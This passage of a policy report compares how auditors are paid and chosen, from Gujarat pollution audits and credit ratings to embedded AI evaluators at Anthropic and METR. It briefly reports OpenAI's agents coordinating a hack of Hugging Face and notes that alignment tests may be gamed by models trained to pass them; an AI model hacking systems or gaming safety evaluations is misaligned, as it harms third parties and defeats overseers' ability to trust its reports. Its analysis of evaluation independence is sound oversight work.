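Gujarat adopted most of the package on January 23, 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study. Software assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. Plants again pay their auditors, but at a fixed price. The new rules also provided for academic experts to recheck some of the auditors' work. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie lists the accuracy bonus among the reforms the state adopted, although it is the only part of the package with separate evidence in its favor.

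Random assignment of auditors was still in place in April 2020. A board order that month, reproduced in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020), delayed that year's audits because of the pandemic but kept the random allotment.

India's national auditor, CAG, concluded that "the very purpose" of the audit scheme was "defeated." *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined the audit reports of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six reports estimated a plant's total pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units for two gases. Some figures did not match those from the board's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The board had not pursued the missing data with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

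CAG's findings don't contradict the experiment. CAG looked at power stations, refineries and cement works as well as textile plants, and it did not say whether the mismatched figures erred in the plants' favor. Unconverted units are a failure of rigor, which random assignment doesn't fix. They also suggest that nobody at the board was reading the reports closely. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits the board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, to about 31,000, while the number of samples it analyzed each year rose by only a quarter. Plants in the experiment had cleaned up because they expected penalties, and a regulator this stretched may not impose many.

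The national government has since copied the idea in rules issued in August 2025, which create registered environmental auditors and assign them to projects at random. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things, an official's findings prevail if they conflict with the auditor's, and nothing requires the government to publish the audits. Officials could therefore overrule a sound audit as easily as a faulty one, and outsiders without access to the reports would not know which had happened.

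### When customers can choose a lenient tester

In Gujarat's old system, the tested party paid the auditor, and auditors competed with one another. Studies of vehicle inspections help show what competition adds. In New York, drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and compared those with many competitors to those with few.

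Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. This is direct evidence for one part of the payment conflict, the added chance of losing a client after an honest report. The problem seems to be worst where facilities can't compete on price, because leniency is then one of the few things they can offer. Drivers have little reason to prefer an accurate test, since most of the harm from their exhaust falls on other people.

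The New York study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few in ways that affect pass rates. But research in Chile supports the same conclusion. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a working paper on vehicle inspections there, finds that misreporting emerges as soon as competition is introduced. Giving each local market to a single inspection company lowered approval rates without making the service worse. Companies still competed, but for a government contract instead of for individual drivers. Lower approval rates could in principle mean unfair failures, but a company with no rival gains little from failing good cars unless it can charge for the retest.

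The evidence on credit ratings is more disputed. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch became a serious third competitor around 2000. Fitch gained more ground in some industries than in others. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used corporate ratings from the mid-1990s to 2006 to test whether the two older agencies behaved differently where Fitch was strong.

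As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the older agencies' ratings rose too. The effect was modest, at most about half a step for a typical difference in Fitch's share (a step is the distance between, say, A and A+). The ratings also became less informative. They were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they were worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

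However, Fitch did not enter industries at random. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) adjusted for lasting differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, the relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings disappeared. The case that competition loosens testing is therefore strong for vehicle inspections but uncertain for corporate credit ratings. A plausible reason is that investors lose money on a bad rating and may notice which agencies are lax, while nobody checks on a garage that passed a dirty car.

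### The plan to assign rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages. A bank that created such a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to payment up front. This made shopping around more expensive, but the bank still chose the agency.

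In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change proposed by Senator Al Franken. A new board, made up mostly of investors, would assign an agency to give each of these complex securities its first rating. The board could assign agencies by lottery, by rotation or by giving more work to those with better records. The bank would still pay for that rating and could buy others elsewhere. Gujarat later adopted a similar reform, in which the tested party paid but someone else chose the tester.

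The House of Representatives had not passed such a plan, and the negotiators who merged the two bills replaced it with a study. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the matter for two years and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) recommended a public discussion instead. The SEC held one in May 2013 and never created the board. In 2014 it tightened its rules to keep sales considerations out of the agencies' ratings.

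The agencies had an obvious interest in opposing the plan, but some of the objections were serious. An agency that is sure of its share of the work has less reason to improve. Investors might treat a rating from an agency assigned by a federal board as a government endorsement and stop doing their own analysis, which was part of what had gone wrong before the crisis. It was also unclear whether the government could legally control who issues ratings, since they are arguably opinions.

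The hardest problem was telling which agencies were good. Suppose one agency thinks each of 100 similar bonds has a 2% chance of default, and another thinks the chance is 4%. If three of the bonds default, the result fits both forecasts about equally well (the chance of exactly three defaults is about 18% under the first forecast and 20% under the second). Even that result may take years to arrive, and it is harder to interpret because bonds often default together in a recession. Assigning work by lottery avoids this problem, but gives the worst agency as much work as the best.

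Politics probably mattered as much as any of these arguments. The two-year study moved the decision from a Senate angry about the crisis to an agency with dozens of other rules to write. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the old system didn't work, and the regulator had helped design the replacement.

### From measurements to judgment

Gujarat's auditors measured known substances by a standard method, and a second team could repeat the measurement ten days later. When the auditors' readings repeatedly differed from the second team's by a wide margin, always in the client's favor, there was little doubt that the auditors had skewed them. An expert who judges whether a company's safety plan is adequate, or whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon, has no such number to report, and two honest experts may disagree.

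Back-checks can still reveal bias in judgments, but only over many cases, because one lenient opinion proves nothing. If nearly all of 50 opinions are more lenient than a second expert's, the pattern is hard to explain without bias. Duflo and colleagues had more than 1,100 paired readings. An AI evaluator that examines five models a year would take a decade to accumulate 50 comparisons, and both the models and the tests would have changed long before then.

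The accuracy bonus transfers even less well. Paying for agreement with a second measurement works when both testers measure the same fact, but experts paid to agree with a second expert will try to guess what that person thinks. An evaluator who notices a danger that others have missed would lose money by reporting it.

A better substitute may be to plant a known flaw in a set of safety documents, or in a copy of an AI model, and see whether the evaluator finds and reports it. Duflo and colleagues considered this kind of test impractical for pollution. An employer can test a cashier's honesty by secretly adding $20 to the cash register and seeing whether the cashier reports the surplus, but the regulator could hardly ask factories to pollute more in order to test the auditors. With a planted flaw, the evaluator's report could be checked against a known right answer, which usually doesn't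 exist, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one.

Random assignment can work in other fields with some adjustment. A pollution auditor can start work at an unfamiliar plant the same day, whereas a financial auditor may need months to learn a client's books. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year. A fixed term of several years, which the tested party can neither shorten nor renew, would give the tester time to learn without making the next contract depend on the findings. However, the tester could also grow friendly with the people being tested during that time. Random assignment also changes little where only two or three organizations can do the work.

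Some evidence suggests that business pressure affects expert judgment too. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one rating agency, where one team dealt with clients and rated complex securities and another monitored the ratings afterward. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the teams had different jobs, but they worked for the same agency and judged the same kind of security.

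Judgment also leaves more room for self-deception, which penalties do little to deter. An auditor who records a particulate reading without taking a sample knows the number is made up, but an expert who has come to see a client's safety team as competent may sincerely rate its work too highly.

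## Accenture at Anthropic: AI evaluation paid for by the developer

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its Claude AI models from inside Anthropic. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay for the work, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their pollution auditors before the state changed the rules. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Claude. Eleven days later, six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, whom they will probably hire and pay in a similar way.

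### What Accenture will do

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test the models, attack them to find weaknesses, and check the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. It will also assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended.

Faculty's staff will be embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the people making them. They can also check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, which can't be checked by testing the finished model. PIP fooled its certifier by hiding the unapproved gel before each announced visit, but it is harder for a company to deceive an evaluator who is there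 every day.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, or about $400 million a year between them. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that could pay for far more than a yearly audit of one company. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the two sums commitments, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording, "expect to invest." The money is for building capacity in general, so Anthropic's billion may not all go to Accenture as fees.

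Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it thinks pooled or government funding would be better but will pay for this work directly because neither exists yet. The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic is paying, but not why it also had to choose the evaluator or why it chose a business partner.

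### Customer, partner and evaluator

Accenture had close ties to Anthropic before September. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies use Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is now the tool's largest user, according to Stanciuc.

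As a customer, Accenture wants to know about Claude's faults, because a model that damages code or leaks a client's data would cost it money. Hartford had a similar reason to look for cracks in the boilers it insured. But as with Hartford, concern for its own losses gives Accenture little reason to look for dangers to outsiders, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

As Anthropic's partner, Accenture earns money when companies adopt Claude, so a damning report would hurt its sales. Suppose it makes $20 million a year in profit from evaluating Anthropic and $80 million from Claude consulting, and that an unfavorable report has a 30% chance of ending the evaluation work and reduces the consulting profit by 10% (all figures are invented). Publishing such a report would then cost Accenture $6 million a year on average in evaluation profit and $8 million in consulting profit.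 If a pooled fund chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluation loss would largely disappear, but the consulting loss would remain.

The real loss might be smaller, because Accenture doesn't depend on Claude alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A client that gave up on Claude might pay Accenture to install OpenAI's models instead. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives the evaluator inside Anthropic a commercial interest in a competitor's products.

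Deloitte and PwC, two other large consulting firms, are also Anthropic partners. A developer that wants an evaluator with thousands of employees and no stake in selling its models may have trouble finding one.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of evaluation organizations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet. It does not rule out payment by the developer, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluator can count on its funding even after an unflattering report. By these standards, the joint business group is a more obvious problem than the fee.

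Some of the signatories run organizations that could do this work, so they would benefit if developers ruled out firms like Accenture. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's twelve members have close ties to the industry and to a small group of donors. The head of Guidelight, an AI standards group, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A former job is a weaker tie than a current business partnership, but Bak-Coleman is right that signing such a letter does not make anyone independent.

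### The five roles at Anthropic

Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture will want to earn back the billion dollars it has invested. Very few companies build frontier models, so if Accenture lost Anthropic as a client, it might be left with expensive specialists and little work for them. But after investing so much, it would also lose a great deal if a scandal made its reports worthless. Which pressure is stronger will depend on whether anyone besides Anthropic insists on a strict evaluator, as insurers and cities did for UL.

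Anthropic also selects the evaluator. It could have paid and let someone else choose, as British financial firms must when their regulator appoints an expert to review them. Stanciuc describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, so Anthropic may add others. The forum's letter calls for several evaluators, covering different risks and free to say publicly where they disagree. If two of them examined the same risk, each would back-check the other.

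Anthropic says many details of embedded evaluation are still open, and no outside body has written the test, so Anthropic and Accenture will have to work out the methods together. This flexibility is somewhat useful because evaluators who notice something odd during training can investigate it without waiting for a new protocol. But it also lets Anthropic influence which questions the evaluators ask.

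Anthropic also controls access. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American reactors. A utility can't remove its resident inspector, whose authority comes from the law, but Accenture's access comes from Anthropic. Evaluators that take no fee face the same difficulty, including METR, a donor-funded organization that has also worked with Anthropic.

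The least clear part of the arrangement is who will decide what to publish. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to report incidents and give the public a better account of AI's benefits and risks, but acknowledges that there are no standards for reporting their findings. In its letter, the forum demands that evaluators keep full editorial control and publish both their findings and the evidence. Developers could ask for temporary redactions to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, but not to remove criticism. A contract with these terms would substantially reduce doubts about the arrangement.

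### Outside auditors by December 31

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

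The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they must hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Companies also had only about four weeks to hire an auditor after the White House published the dates, which favors firms they already know. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

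The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and so presumably to pay for one. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. It therefore wouldn't stop a company from hiring an auditor that also sells it other services. Its four layers also don't limit how long a company can keep the same auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, which helps if managers want to ignore a finding but doesn't inform the public.

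Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, find no problems within it and issue a favorable report that customers take as approval of the whole system. Another might assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from the accreditation and minimum qualifications the article recommends. The argument is still sound, since UL's early refusal to act as a consulting engineer dealt with the same problem.

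American law already restricts financial auditors' ties to the companies they audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, a listed company's board audit committee hires the auditor and sets the fee, the lead partner must rotate off after five years, and the auditor may not sell the client certain kinds of consulting. Securities regulations also prohibit most joint business ventures between the two. An accounting firm with ties to Anthropic like Accenture's almost certainly could not audit Anthropic's accounts.

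AI companies could adopt the first of these rules without waiting for legislation. The accord already requires an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports. That committee could also choose the auditor and approve any other work the auditor does for the company. Its members would still be directors of the company being tested, but the managers under examination could no longer replace an auditor they disliked.

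### Auditor rules in three states

State laws will require some audits and start to regulate who can do them. The table draws on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures.

| State law, enacted in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
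| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for verification organizations |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study and recommend how to license auditors |

Illinois goes furthest, because it will require large developers to undergo audits. The law also sets requirements for publishing the results, while the accord's auditors report to the board. It requires auditors to be "financially independent", which more plausibly refers to ownership and other financial ties than to audit fees. On that reading developers can go on paying, though a strict version of it might exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic because of their joint business. If the phrase ruled out anyone who accepted a fee from the developer, someone else would have to pay, and no fund for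 this exists yet.

A developer that volunteers for an audit usually hopes to convince somebody, but one that is legally required to have an audit may only want to satisfy the law as cheaply and easily as possible, like drivers at New York's inspection garages.

California's registry could keep out the worst auditors. But if developers choose from the list, they can leave an auditor they find too strict, as medical device manufacturers can in Europe. The registry's effect will depend largely on whether anyone checks the auditors' work and whether California removes auditors who do it poorly. Virginia's licensing system is further off, since its legislators are expected to consider a bill in early 2027.

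The Transparency Coalition hopes that AI auditors will become like the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. (Accenture began as Arthur Andersen's consulting business and separated from it in 2000, before the scandal.) But the risk of collapse did not prevent Andersen's audit failure. AI auditors are also less likely to be exposed, because a company's accounts eventually have to match its cash, while a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years.

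### The companies selling audits

A commercial market was already forming before the December deadline. AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint product. According to Desai, it combines SOC 2, an established examination of how companies protect customer data, with AIUC's certification for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The certification includes technical testing every quarter. Regular retesting suits a product that changes often, and it also gives the certifier a steady income from each client.

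Many businesses sell AI agents, so a certifier of agents can survive losing one as a client, as UL could survive losing a radio manufacturer. Companies that buy agents may also insist on a certificate first. Evaluators of frontier models, by contrast, have only a handful of possible clients, and most of the people those models might harm have no say in the purchase.

The market also overlaps with the nonprofit evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani signed the forum's letter, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and had an early advisory role at Transluce, another evaluator. The field is so small that people with the right skills will often have worked for several of the organizations involved. A rule against all past connections would leave almost nobody to do the work, but evaluators can at least disclose those connections.

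Developers already pay some of SecureBio's costs, and several have signaled that they will use more outside evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company would welcome embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum cites similar public statements from the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Unless another payer appears, these developers will probably fund their evaluators directly too.

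### What a large paid evaluator can offer

The best argument for the Accenture model is that it can start now and grow quickly. A pooled fund requires rivals to agree on contributions, and a levy requires legislation. A developer can sign a contract with a consulting firm in weeks. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year in salary, computing and overhead (an invented figure), the planned $400 million a year would support 1,000 of them. Accenture already recruits and trains specialists on that scale. Even a somewhat lenient organization of that size might find faults that a strict one with ten employees had no time to look for.

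Anthropic also values Accenture's experience with how businesses and governments use AI. That experience could help Accenture notice problems that rarely come up in a laboratory, such as a model taking a dangerous shortcut in a company's software. It is less obviously useful for judging whether a model is hiding its intentions.

Accenture's size should also help it stay independent. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year. The stricter of the thresholds that Brundage and colleagues mention is 10% of yearly fees, and $200 million is below that for any firm with more than $2 billion in revenue. Accenture's revenue is many times larger. Accenture could also pay damages that would bankrupt a small nonprofit, so liability could deter it if a court were willing to impose any.

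But Faculty's evaluation team will do the evaluation, not Accenture as a whole. Anthropic may provide a large share of that team's work, and its managers' careers could depend on keeping the contract. Accenture's leaders could reduce this pressure by judging the team on the quality of its work instead of its revenue and by keeping it separate from the staff who sell Claude services. Reuters reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors seem to regard the deal as good business.

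Evaluators who work inside the company are also more likely to deceive themselves, because they will share meetings, tools and perhaps lunches with the people whose work they judge. Rotating individual evaluators every year or two would limit this but lose some expertise.

### Auditing without settled methods

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is mainly about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test.

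If Cotra is right, much of Accenture's alignment work will consist of expert judgment, which is far harder to back-check than a pollution reading. This is a reason to be cautious about certificates, but not to keep evaluators out until the science matures. Evaluators with employee-like access can already check simpler matters, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled a safety team, or whether an incident report left out something important. They can answer these questions from records and interviews, so Accenture's access and staff may be valuable here even if its alignment assessments are open to dispute.

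For the harder judgments, Cotra wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards don't have to rest on opaque opinion. Other experts could then examine the test results and say whether they would have reached the same conclusion. They could not check what the evaluators chose not to test, but their scrutiny would make it riskier for Accenture to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

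## METR: AI evaluation paid for by donors

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had chosen Accenture for similar work a month earlier. METR has no fee to lose by criticizing Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine the company's unreleased models.

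### Donors and governments

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR now names more than a dozen other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Longview Philanthropy, which combines gifts from many donors. Britain's AI Security Institute also contributes, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

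METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is nearly twice what IIHS took in during 2023, though METR's donors may pay over several years. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether the largest donor supplies 5% of the money or 50%. Some of this information may be confidential. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of secrecy.

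Donations can stop suddenly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fall may look worse than it was, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. But Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The remaining assets would last a little over two years at the 2024 rate of spending.

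A shortage of money would be a particular problem for METR because it competes with AI developers for staff. If it had to cut salaries, some of its researchers would probably leave for the companies they had been assessing. An endowment like Stiftung Warentest's would reduce this risk, but $71 million would be a small endowment for an organization with METR's costs.

### Gifts from developers' employees

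METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI developers. It excluded senior decision-makers and wanted such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. Even with those limits, people whose pay and shares depended on the companies whose models METR tested could have supplied a large part of its budget.

METR has since closed this route and now refuses any gift that comes from an employee of a frontier developer or is made "at the direction of" one, according to its *Why donate?* The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through funds that a charity legally owns but distributes on the donor's advice. As worded, the rule doesn't cover former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares.

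METR promises to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff write down any potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding if METR applies it strictly, but METR's own people decide what the reasonable outsider would think.

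### The price of an investigation

AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. These donations can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Attackers who stole a digital key from METR used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, all supplied free by an unnamed developer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information.

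METR's own work can use credits even faster. In a post on October 14, 2026, it put the credits for six days of investigation at about $400,000 and estimated that a two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. At the same daily rate, two months of credits would cost about $4 million, so METR must expect heavier use or other large costs. Seven such investigations would use up the whole $71 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a developer, which is a much narrower job, would cost only $300,000 to $600,000.

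Free credits are therefore worth a lot to METR, and a developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome report. For models already on sale, METR could end this dependence by paying the ordinary price, as IIHS does when it buys a car from a dealer. Its donors would then have to pay for access that developers now provide at little cost to themselves.

### Permission to test

Donor funding cannot give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, a developer's training records or frank conversations with its engineers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not given evaluators access to developers' live internal systems. Without that access, evaluators struggle to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, in which case testing them only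 after release is too late.

Having many donors protects METR from depending on any one of them, though working with several developers doesn't give it the same protection. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but if OpenAI shut it out, the other four could not supply OpenAI's models. METR staff have said in the past that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's own capacity.

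In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, according to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The first data was too limited, so OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to see more. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them this extra access, but METR had no power to insist on it.

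In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. METR had to accept the narrower terms or forgo the access they offered.

### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six members got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by Akinai (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

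Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR satisfies that condition more easily than many alternatives would, because it takes no fees or donations from Anthropic.

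According to Akinai, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. It may redact any non-public information, but METR may tell readers that it did so and whether the findings depend heavily on what is missing. These terms are better than the previous ones, which would have let Anthropic block the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of one part of the company's August report. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they had less non-public evidence to discuss.

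In its first big assessment under closer access, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. A company whose models help build better models might outpace its safeguards. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

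That reason is believable because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI in research would be valuable to its rivals. METR also published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is far more than INPO tells the public about a nuclear plant. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, and outside experts who might have interpreted it differently never saw it.

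The more closely METR works with a developer, the more its readers may have to rely on its word, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis of evidence they can't see. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, but Anthropic decides what each of them sees. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

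### Disagreeing with Anthropic in public

METR has criticized Anthropic's safety reports while depending on the company for access. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR released its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

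METR disagreed again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

An evaluator that cared only about being invited back would probably have left out both points. But neither criticism did Anthropic much harm. A finding serious enough to delay a major release would be a harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism.

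In 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR's reviewers said they had taken many of the company's statements on trust and that their methods would not catch a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should help, because METR can now look for some of the answers itself.

### Who funds the other evaluations

Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from their developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. It traces each of the 519 evaluations cited to whoever conducted it and to that organization's funders. Developers conducted 68% of the evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 conducted by others, or a little over two per system card.

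The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some took money from developers they helped evaluate. Their funding came from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. With so few evaluators, some funders would turn up repeatedly by chance, but the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be under random allocation.

The count covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss a private grant or an unpublished test. Because it measures citations, a quick run of an old benchmark can weigh as much as weeks of work by a specialist team. Concentrated funding means that several evaluators could lose money in the same year if two or three foundations changed their priorities, but it doesn't show that a funder influenced a result.

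### Donors with shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman objects mainly to the source of the donors' money. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and the evaluators describe themselves as independent. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that monitored those companies.

Part of this chain is public for METR. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large investment round and that Eric Schmidt had taken part. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR. The announcement doesn't show what stake in Anthropic, if any, either man holds now.

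When asked about its ties, METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers. That is accurate, but it doesn't answer a complaint about investors. Bak-Coleman expects another reply, that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. If the AI company does well, those donors will not profit personally, but their charities will still have more to give away.

METR's staff might soften a report without being asked, because they can guess what a donor with shares in the developer would prefer. This is a more realistic worry than a donor funding METR mainly to protect those shares, since such a donor would have little reason to fund an evaluator at all. If the shares were worth $500 million and a damning report cut the developer's value by 2% (both figures are invented), the donor would lose $10 million, which could easily be more than the donor gives the evaluator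 in a year.

Donors who consider advanced AI a threat to humanity might instead welcome alarming findings, much as Consumer Reports' readers might buy more magazines with frightening covers. Many donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, hold that view. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out people at METR for close ties to the movement. However, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is one piece of evidence against a simple bias toward alarm.

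### Former colleagues and a marriage

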